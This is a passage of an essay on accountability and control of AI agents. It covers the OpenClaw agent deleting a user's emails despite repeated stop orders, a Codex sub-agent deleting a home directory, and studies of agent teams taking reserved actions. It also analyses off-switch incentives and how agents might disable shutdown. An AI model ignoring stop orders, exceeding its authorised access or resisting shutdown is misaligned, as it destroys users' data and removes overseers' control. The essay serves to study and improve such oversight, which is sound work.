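The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and their media coverage. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that while a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. US regulations make airline pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it, an older example given in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

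Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. I don't think it was unfair that Vasquez answered for her part. The crumple zone better describes what happened to the rest of the blame, because only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, and she had no say over how Uber built or staffed the car.

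### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Some office workers have less control than Vasquez had. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system regularly at work for at least three months. The six doctors were in the best position because they could overrule the AI and were accountable for the result. Even so, one radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a poor scan might affect its performance. A similar warning could have helped Vasquez while the car kept changing its classification of Herzberg.

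An automated system approved or refused each loan, and the five bankers had to tell customers the decision and explain it. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could do little more than apologize. Two branch managers thought the system had missed something important in bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but they had few ways to add that information or change the result.

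The other five workers used systems that assigned their work or recommended what to do. A recruiting director could reject a recommendation but then had to explain the choice to the team, while accepting one required little explanation.

Lee and colleagues call the general problem an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains accountable for a result after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. They recommend that before deploying a system, organisations work out where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what that person will need. Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also counted rule-based software as AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that run on language models. But the bankers are in much the same position as a support manager who has to explain why a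 contractor's agent refused a refund.

Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). They reported that workers had to defend AI decisions they did not make. This often pushed workers to go along with the AI if they had stopped learning from the people they spoke to.

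The same article describes a paper in the journal Digital Society about a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. In the refund task, one sub-agent sorts the email, another misreads a delivery record, and a third pays the wrong customer, but the manager sees only the payment. The paper's conceptual framework explains how responsibility could disappear, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

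Few AI experts on one panel thought the agent itself could be treated as responsible. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked the panelists whether they agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, said the phrase "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

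Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers in high-stakes matters but thought it might be fine elsewhere. Her view seems sensible for an $80 refund, as long as someone still monitors the total amount refunded.

The article that presented the panel's answers recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommended sharing responsibility among the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decide what it may do. A company can name someone by filling in a form, but sharing responsibility takes much more work, so I expect many companies to do only the first. We can't tell from the panel's vote whether the employee named on the form would have any control.

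### Naming someone who can refuse

Herzberg would have been no safer if Uber had named nobody. Vasquez could fairly answer for watching the road, and someone with authority over design and staffing should have answered for the braking and the missing second operator. This applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition to each decision separately. On this view, the Tempe crash supports naming more people, and more senior ones.

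But naming a responsible person can also become a substitute for control. A company that knows the driver will take the blame has less reason to pay for a second driver. There is no evidence that this was the reasoning at Uber, which said it wanted more cars on the road. The incentive still exists, though, and it would also apply to a shop that puts its support manager's name on 3,000 refunds.

The best reply is that people who are held responsible will demand control, so those who know they will have to answer for a death will insist on working brakes. There is some truth in this, because the bankers who had to explain refusals did want to know what would change the outcome. But they still had few ways to correct the system. Vasquez's prosecution didn't bring about Uber's reforms either. Uber had restored the second operator and Volvo's braking by December 2018, 21 months before prosecutors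 charged her. Uber made these changes after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor, and internal and external reviews.

Being named as the responsible person can even make someone less willing to intervene. If a manager overrules the agent and is wrong, the mistake is hers, whereas if she accepts a wrong answer, she can say that she followed the system as everyone else does. The recruiting director's team already worked this way.

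For the reply to be true, the named person must be able to refuse to run the agent without risking their job, and the company must remain liable whoever is named. Otherwise the company can ignore the refusal or find somebody more agreeable. It would also help if anyone who turned down the named person's request became responsible for the consequences. If the support manager asks for a command that stops all four agents and the shop's owner decides it costs too much, the owner should sign as the responsible controller for anything the command would have prevented. Laws that require companies to appoint an overseer will do little good if they leave this out.

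Uber's drivers did have one small right of this kind. A month before the crash, the company reminded supervisors that drivers who felt too tired to work could go home without being disciplined. If drivers had also been allowed to refuse to go out alone, Uber would have had to persuade them that one person per car was enough.

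## Stopping an agent: an inbox deletion and the off-switch game

In February 2026, Summer Yue could see that her AI agent was deleting her email, but she couldn't stop it. Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, had a working brake within reach but wasn't watching the road. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend.

She ran OpenClaw, the same free software that ran MJ Rathbun, on a Mac mini and gave it orders from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had managed a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks before she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway.

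Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) reposted, shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. One carried the comment "Nuclear option" and covered every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that she later told the agent she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

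The agent had lost Yue's instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads, including emails, takes up space there. When the window fills up, OpenClaw replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

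She therefore learned very little about this risk from her weeks of testing, which showed only that the agent followed the instruction while it still had access to it. A better test would have used an inbox as large as the real one, filled with disposable copies of emails.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction, and it added the rule to a file that survives compaction. This is an improvement, but the rule is still text that the model has to read and follow. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and blamed complacency, as the NTSB had with Uber's drivers.

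### Asking the model to stop and making it stop

In an agent's loop, the model writes each command and the surrounding software runs it. A human can try to stop the agent by sending the model a message and hoping it stops, or by having the software refuse to run the next command, whatever the model writes.

Yue's messages apparently took the first route. By default, OpenClaw passes a message that arrives during a task to the model at its next step, according to its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and "it will not stop"*. The model kept deleting emails, and the screenshot doesn't show whether it had read her messages or hadn't received them yet.

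OpenClaw also had a stop of the second kind. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue the software recognised a message consisting only of the word "stop". Her three messages were clearly orders to stop, but none consisted of that word alone. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of stop phrases in a test release. It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", allowed exclamation marks at the end, and covered several more languages. The list now includes all three of Yue's orders.

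The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, that's the wrong folder" goes to the model. This is reasonable because someone who writes "stop archiving the bank's emails" probably wants the agent to carry on with everything else, but a frightened person doesn't check her wording against a list.

Users can change how OpenClaw treats messages that arrive during a task. In one mode, any new message ends the current run. Yue's message at 6:00, which only asked what was going on, would then have saved her remaining emails. But a casual question could also interrupt hours of work. Another mode holds messages until the run is over, so a stop order that isn't on the list would reach the model only after the agent had finished deleting.

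A stop button avoids the problem of wording, and it should work from a phone. Willison notes that controlling a computer from a phone is one of OpenClaw's big selling points, so its users will often be away from the machine when something goes wrong. Yue could run to hers, but if she had rented a server in another country, she would have needed a remote command that worked.

To enforce a stop, the software has to kill the running command as well as refuse new ones. Otherwise, a single command that deletes 2,000 emails will delete all 2,000 even after the user says stop. For commands that run in the background, OpenClaw instructs users to ask the agent to kill them, which means relying on the model again.

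### Stopping everything the agent started

Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and the next level does the same. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If the human halts only the first, the other 39 keep working. The standard settings in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* allow five active sub-agents per agent and five levels below the main one. In theory that permits 3,906 agents, though an ordinary computer would presumably fail well before reaching that number.

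To stop an agent and all the sub-agents under it, the software must record which agent started which and pass the stop down to each of them. *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, from OpenClaw's documentation, explains that OpenClaw does this only for some kinds of stop.

| Event | Effect on the sub-agents |
|---|---|
| The user sends the command /stop in the main chat | The whole tree stops |
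| Another program cancels one particular run | The sub-agents from that run stop, along with any they started |
| Another program sends the ordinary abort command without naming a run | They carry on |
| The main agent finishes its turn or runs out of time | They carry on |
| OpenClaw restarts | Sub-agents that the restart interrupted can resume |

Restarting a misbehaving computer, most people's first idea, might bring the sub-agents back, whereas OpenClaw treats an explicit stop as final. Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running even after an explicit stop.

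The order in which agents are stopped also matters. Cloudflare's *sub agents* describes a command that halts a sub-agent immediately but keeps its stored data, and the sub-agent starts again the next time the program calls it. Stopping a sub-agent therefore achieves little if the agent that uses it is still running. It is safer to stop the top-level agent first, then the agents below it, and to prevent anything in the queue from starting in the meantime.

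The human also needs to know whether the stop worked. OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents stopped and how many didn't, and it treats an incomplete stop as an error. A controller who sees "38 stopped, 2 failed" can deal with the remaining two, but she would probably miss them if the message were only "stopped".

### Cutting off access

She can also leave the processes running and revoke their credentials. If the furniture shop cancels the key that its refund agents use, the payment company will refuse requests from all four. Nobody has to find the agents first, so this works even if one is running on a forgotten server. OpenClaw makes a similar check after a restart and resumes work only if the person who started it still has access.

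This works only if each agent has no other means of access. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent can fall back on credentials that all the agents share, and no setting prevents this. Cancelling an agent's own credentials may therefore not cut it off, while cancelling the shared ones may cut off agents that were doing nothing wrong. Even without credentials, an agent can still delete files on its own computer. Revocation can also be slow. In Ramil and colleagues' trading bot example, it took four minutes, longer than the exchange in Yue's screenshot.

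### Half-finished work and a safe place to stop

A sudden stop can also cause damage. Suppose the shop halts its paying sub-agent after it sends a refund but before it marks the request as paid. When the work resumes, the request still looks unpaid, so the customer may get a second refund. To reduce this risk, resumed sub-agents in OpenClaw check uncertain results before they continue. The payment company could help by giving each refund a unique number and rejecting duplicates.

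How an agent should respond to a stop depends on its job. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes an interruption as switching the agent to a different set of instructions, called an interruption policy. A robot at the edge of a cliff might step back rather than freeze. A refund agent could complete or reverse the payment in progress, start no others and record where it stopped. An email agent is safer if it can only move emails to a trash folder, since a stop that comes three minutes late then does very little harm.

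But an agent that is allowed to tidy up first has a reason to keep running, and the tidying itself may be what has gone wrong. Operating systems send a program a signal to close, then kill it if it hasn't closed after a short wait. The same method would suit agents. The shop could allow 30 seconds for an orderly finish and then cut everything off, accepting that it might have to sort out one or two payments by hand.

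Orseau and Armstrong left planned interruptions as an open problem. If the shop stops its agents every night at 2 am, they should not start a long job at 1:55. An agent that plans for a stop in this way is useful, but it could also use the warning to avoid the stop.

### Why an agent might resist

All the mechanisms so far work only if the agent does not tamper with them. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to change the software that is supposed to stop it. In published tests, some language models interfered with their own shutdown, while others complied. The wording of the instructions made a large difference.

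An agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because being switched off will usually prevent it from achieving that goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* and asked when an agent would do better by leaving the switch alone.

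The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human. It wants to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U exactly and has only a set of probabilities. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of the action.
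- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A human who always decides correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. So the value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and the better of its other two options:

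Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, suppose an email agent can delete a batch of old messages. There is a 60% chance that the owner wants a clean inbox, which makes the deletion worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she needs the messages, which makes it worth −10. Deleting them immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will block the deletion if she needs the messages. An agent designed only to serve her interests therefore gains 4 by letting her keep control of the off switch.

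The argument depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about what is good for her. If it treats her decision as random, waiting is never better than choosing the better of the other two options. In the game's terms, Yue's messages were excellent evidence that the deletion was worth less than zero, so an agent that reasoned this way would have stopped at 6:01. The game is a guide to how developers might build agents, and nothing suggests that OpenClaw's agent reasoned this way.

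### When the human makes mistakes

The human in the game knows what she wants and never presses the wrong button. Suppose instead that she gets it wrong with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. She then allows a good deletion with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking may also cause a loss c, such as the owner's time. The agent then does better by waiting only if 6 − 10e − c is more than 2, which means that e must be below 0.4 − c/10. If c is 0, the agent should wait for any owner who is wrong less than 40% of the time. If c is 1, the limit falls to 30%. If c is 4, the agent gains nothing by asking, even if the owner is never wrong.

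The 40% is also the chance that the agent is wrong if it acts alone. With the same stakes of +10 and −10, this holds for any action the agent thinks is probably good. The agent should ask the human when the human is wrong less often than it is, by enough to outweigh the trouble of asking.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect human for free | Error rate below which asking is better, if it is free | The same, if asking costs 0.4 |
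|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% | 16% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% | Never better |

The support manager who clicks "approve" on everything doesn't fit this formula, because she allows every action, good or bad. Asking her is worth 2 − c, which is worse than not asking. An agent that had learned this would have no reason to send her approval prompts.

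Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a slightly more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's worth to her and a larger β means she is less reliable. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. They again found that the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and the human is more reliable.

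"The Off-Switch Game" says it can be right for a machine to withhold its off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer one, because the car's task is clear and the toddler wouldn't know when to press the button. This is sensible for toddlers. But in the game the robot estimates how reliable the human is, and an agent that wrongly judges its owner to be as unreliable as a toddler will disable the switch even though it is trying to help.

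### The price of keeping an agent unsure

A developer might respond by making the agent less certain about what its owner wants, so that it always has a reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy estimate of the human's preferences. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If its designers make it less certain than the evidence warrants, it has more reason to wait but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to accept correction and one that is too uncertain to be useful.

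As the agent learns what its owner likes, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can learn from something other than the switch being pressed, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

I think this is the most serious weakness of relying on an agent's incentives. We most need an off switch when an agent is confident and wrong, which is when the agent in the game has the least reason to wait. Developers should still try to build agents that are appropriately unsure of themselves, since those agents will ask more useful questions and have less reason to interfere with the switch. But the switch should work regardless of what the agent has concluded, and the agent shouldn't have permissions over the software that enforces it.

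### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may not know everything the agent knows. Yue knew which emails mattered to her, but the agent had been reading the inbox. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

In the paper's main example, an agent helps a human delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

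| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because it crashes the computer |
| She has version 2.0 | −1, because the files stay where they are | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code but can't tell her which kind it has. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average result over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

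They can do better if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. If the human knows the agent does this, she can infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking to each other. So an agent that shares the human's interests exactly and assumes she is perfectly rational will bypass her half the time.

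The obvious remedy is to let the agent explain. If it can tell her which code it has, she can approve only the combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring to her is one of the best possible policies. This is a reason to include the evidence in an approval prompt. For example, "Delete 214 emails?" is a poor prompt if the agent knows that 30 of them are from the owner's accountant.

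Smaller improvements in what the human knows or what the agent can tell her can reduce her control, though. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks a human who knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the whole number, the agent's best policy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code and run the other immediately. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but she controls fewer decisions. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which allowing the agent one extra message changes its behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

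The human gets a better result each time, but this is reassuring only if the payoffs include everything she cares about, and Garber and colleagues point out that real payoff functions often don't. They also assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoffs and that the game lasts for one round, so they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. I take the result mainly as a warning against assuming that a well-meaning agent will always ask.

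### Agents that learn to avoid interruptions

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but many agents learn from experience, and interruptions can teach them unwanted behavior. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

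Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns. They compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, so an interruption doesn't affect its estimate. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a human forced it. An agent using Sarsa therefore learns that situations where people interrupt it are worth less, and starts to avoid them. The fix is to have Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

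The proof requires the agent to sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, because an agent that people interrupt constantly can't explore enough to learn its job. The chance that a press works must rise towards 100% over time, but it can't start there. On one schedule that the proof allows, the chance after t steps is 1 − 1/log t, so about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. Other schedules do better, but the remaining failures may still worry people who work next to the robot.

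A refund agent doesn't normally learn while it works, but developers do use trial-and-error learning to train language models on long tasks. If they score an interrupted attempt as a failure, they could accidentally teach a model to avoid interruptions. Discarding interrupted attempts may not solve this, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so is likely to introduce another bias.

### Passing the switch on to sub-agents

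An agent could stop when told to and still leave 39 others running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described this problem long before people used agents that start other agents. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system shouldn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge of it, and it should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least tell someone. When it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, it must also preserve people's ability to shut it down, so anything it creates must be corrigible too.

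One approach is to give the agent two goals. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then pursues the goal of shutting down safely. This agent has a reason to keep its shutdown code and to build the same behaviour into its sub-agents. But it will try to keep people away from the button if it expects to score better on the normal goal, and will try to get someone to press it if it expects to score better on the shutdown goal.

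Developers could add a compensating reward so that the agent gets the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the button. But the agent would then have no incentive to keep the button working or to connect it to a new sub-agent. MIRI, the research institute where three of the four researchers worked, said in its 2014 announcement, *New paper*, that no proposal had yet met all the researchers' requirements and that the problem was "wide-open". As of 2023, no published algorithm had met all of them.

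OpenClaw's stop command doesn't depend on the main agent's willingness to be stopped, because the software keeps the list of sub-agents and passes the stop on to them. The list only includes sub-agents started through OpenClaw. If the agent uses an ordinary command to start another program on a rented server, that program isn't on the list and the stop doesn't reach it. A government with the power to order a shutdown would have the same difficulty. Some developers also deliberately build agents with no stop command.

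An owner who wants a working stop can make it harder for agents to get around. She can prevent them from starting other agents unless the software records it, and she can make every important action depend on a credential she controls. For the refund task, that credential could be a single payment key that all four agents need and that the manager can cancel from her phone. She should also test the stop on an ordinary working day, with all four agents running, before she needs it in an emergency.

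## Responsibility when agents delegate to agents: Google DeepMind's proposal

In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this and traced it to an agent that had full access to the user's files, although the request had never authorised that access. A good stop command might have saved some of the files, but it wouldn't have settled who was responsible for losing the rest, because another agent gave the sub-agent its instructions.

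Five months earlier, three researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed an answer in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). The paper describes how agents should choose, supervise and pay one another, and who should be accountable when something goes wrong. The researchers did not build the system or test any of its rules, so *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) is wrong to describe their work as an empirical study.

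### Handing over more than the work

Most multi-agent software only divides a job among agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. In the refund task, the main agent gives the paying sub-agent the authority to send money, the responsibility for sending it to the right people, and accountability if it doesn't. If the main agent hands over only the work, the sub-agent may spend the shop's money before anyone has decided who is accountable for the payment.

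The word "transfer" is slightly misleading, because an agent that delegates a task stays accountable for it. Each agent in the chain is liable, under its contract, to the party that delegated to it. If the sub-agent pays the wrong customer, the shop holds the main agent liable even though the sub-agent made the mistake, and the main agent seeks compensation from the sub-agent.

Monitoring follows the same links. The main agent checks the sub-agent's work and sends the shop a signed report, so the shop mostly has to judge whether the main agent checks well. This spares the shop from inspecting every agent, but if one agent in the middle checks carelessly, the shop can miss everything that happens below it.

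### How much oversight a task needs

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task. Three of them do most to determine how much oversight it should get.

| Property | In the refund task | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how much harm a failure would do | A wrong refund costs $80, but a leaked customer database could ruin the shop | In critical areas, agents get access only while the task lasts, and a human may have to approve it |
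| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | Delivery records show whether a sofa arrived, but no record shows whether an apology was warm enough | A result that is hard to check calls for a more trusted agent or expensive human oversight |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effects | The agent can rewrite a draft email but can't take back one it has sent | After a reversible failure, the system may try another agent; after an irreversible and critical one, it must stop or call a human |

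Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If the task is too vague to check, the agent should keep splitting it until each piece can be checked, for example by an automated test. This is sensible, but more pieces can mean more hand-overs, and pieces that each pass their test can still combine into something harmful. They warn that someone could break an illegal project into harmless-looking parts so that no agent sees the overall purpose.

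### How instructions change along a chain

We can reasonably expect a person to check what her own agent did. But it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect her to audit an agent five delegations away, which she didn't choose and may never have heard of. Tomašev and colleagues call the result an accountability vacuum. It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because every step might have been predictable to someone who was watching.

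Part of the problem is the "zone of indifference", organisation theorists' term for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent's safety training and standing instructions set this range, and the agent complies with any request that doesn't break a hard rule.

Suppose the support manager asks the main agent to clear the backlog by Friday. The main agent tells a second agent to resolve all open requests quickly. The second tells a third to spend no more than a minute on each, and the third tells the paying agent to approve anything doubtful. Each instruction is a fair reading of the one before, but the shop pays every fraudulent claim. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a human. They acknowledge that people stop reading these questions when they get too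 many.

Xu and colleagues tested agents, alone and in teams, on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker involved. Each task included actions that the user had reserved for later approval. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter but not fax it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. With one level of supervising agents, the figure was 2.7%, and with three levels it was 19.8%. The deeper teams also finished 4.6 percentage points more of the work. They made more hand-overs and used tools more often, so depth alone may not explain the increase in reserved actions.

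In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led a team of either other Sol agents or agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Both kinds of team lost or weakened the user's restriction in about half the tasks, but the all-Sol teams took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% for the teams with Nano workers. A cautious agent at the end of the chain can apparently make up for a bad briefing, but companies have the most reason to save money by using cheaper models there.

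### Two firebreaks

Google DeepMind proposes liability firebreaks, points agreed in advance along a chain of delegation. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human for renewed authority. The system would also keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

If an agent accepts liability, the shop knows whom to claim from, but the wrong refunds still go out because nobody has corrected the instructions, and the shop gets its money back later. A halt delays the task but lets a human correct the instructions before any harm occurs. Accepting liability is therefore suitable for an $80 refund, while a halt is better when money can't repair the loss, as with deleted family photos. The human should choose between them when setting up the task, because an agent designed to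 finish quickly may favor liability to avoid the delay.

To limit the number of halts, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that people approve a set of rules in advance. The agent acts freely within the rules, asks when a case is on the boundary, and escalates or does nothing when a case is outside them.

### A chain with five hand-overs

Suppose a human briefs a main agent, which understands her perfectly, and the task then passes through five hand-overs between agents. If each hand-over preserves her intent with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all five preserve it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Although each hand-over looks reliable, nearly one chain in four ends with an agent doing something she didn't intend.

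The 0.95 figure is assumed but plausible. Estimates in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), based on annotated records of multi-agent runs, imply that about 94% of the useful work survives each briefing. That may be too low, because the calculation counts a misdirected sub-agent's work as a total loss.

Now add one firebreak where the agents halt and ask the human. Assume that each agent passes work to two others, and that the human spends two minutes on each question and always notices and corrects a distorted instruction.

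| Where the agents halt | Chance that a given final agent has the right instructions | Questions for the human | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 77% | 0 | 0 |
| After the first hand-over | 81% | 2 | 4 minutes |
| After the second | 86% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| After the third | 90% | 8 | 16 minutes |
| After the fourth | 95% | 16 | 32 minutes |
| After the fifth, just before acting | 100% | 32 | 64 minutes |

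The agents also have to wait for her. Tomašev and colleagues give no waiting times, so suppose the work itself takes an hour and she answers questions within 30 minutes. With one halt, the job takes up to an hour and a half. If the agents halt at 6 pm and she comes back at 9 am, the job takes 16 hours.

On these assumptions, the best place for a firebreak is just before the first action that nobody can undo. The refund agents could sort and check claims all night, then halt before paying anyone. Instead of sending the manager 32 separate questions, they could send them to the main agent, which would ask her once for all of them. But messages can also lose information on the way up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an agent that couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the agent above it kept sending requests that failed for the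 same reason.

The human will also miss things. If she catches only half of the distorted instructions, the last row falls from 100% to 89%.

Some hand-overs are probably riskier than others. Xu and colleagues found that more than 70% of the losses happened at the first hand-over, where the lead agent restates the task for the others. Suppose the five-step chain still has a 77% chance of success overall, but 70% of the failures come from that first step. A check immediately after it would raise the chance to about 92% and take four minutes of the manager's time. This suggests that reading what the lead agent is about to tell the others is a quick, useful habit for anyone who uses a team of agents.

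Software can do some of this checking without making anyone wait. Xu and colleagues had a separate program turn the user's original request into rules and compare every pending action with them. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models they tested, and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Rules passed from agent to agent, which could only become stricter, blocked far more of the necessary work. But a check against the original request can't enforce a limit the user forgot to mention, so it doesn't replace a human check before an irreversible step.

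### Who pays when the responsible agent is software?

Full liability means little if the agent has nothing to pay with. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent deposit a bond before it starts work. A client who disputes the result would put up a matching sum, and if software couldn't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who gets the money. In their sample bid, which is only meant to illustrate the format, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 and puts up a bond of 50 cents, too little to cover a single wrong refund.

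A bond that covered the worst case would have to be $240,000, because one misunderstanding could affect all 3,000 of the shop's refunds, which average $80. Few contractors would lock up that much money for a small job. But the shop could require the agent to halt for a check after every $4,000, or 50 refunds. A $4,000 bond would then cover every wrong payment since the last check, and the manager would make 60 checks, which would take two hours at two minutes each. The two kinds of firebreak therefore work better together. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already lets a user sign a mandate that limits what an agent can spend.

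Someone still has to provide the bond. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that companies providing high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond. These companies would be responsible if an agent exceeded its authority, while the account holder would be responsible for giving it fraudulent instructions. An agent that "assumes liability" therefore commits a company to pay, and the company must have agreed to this beforehand. The shop also needs a person who can stop the agents, since an insurer can't.

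### Sub-agents in the law of agency

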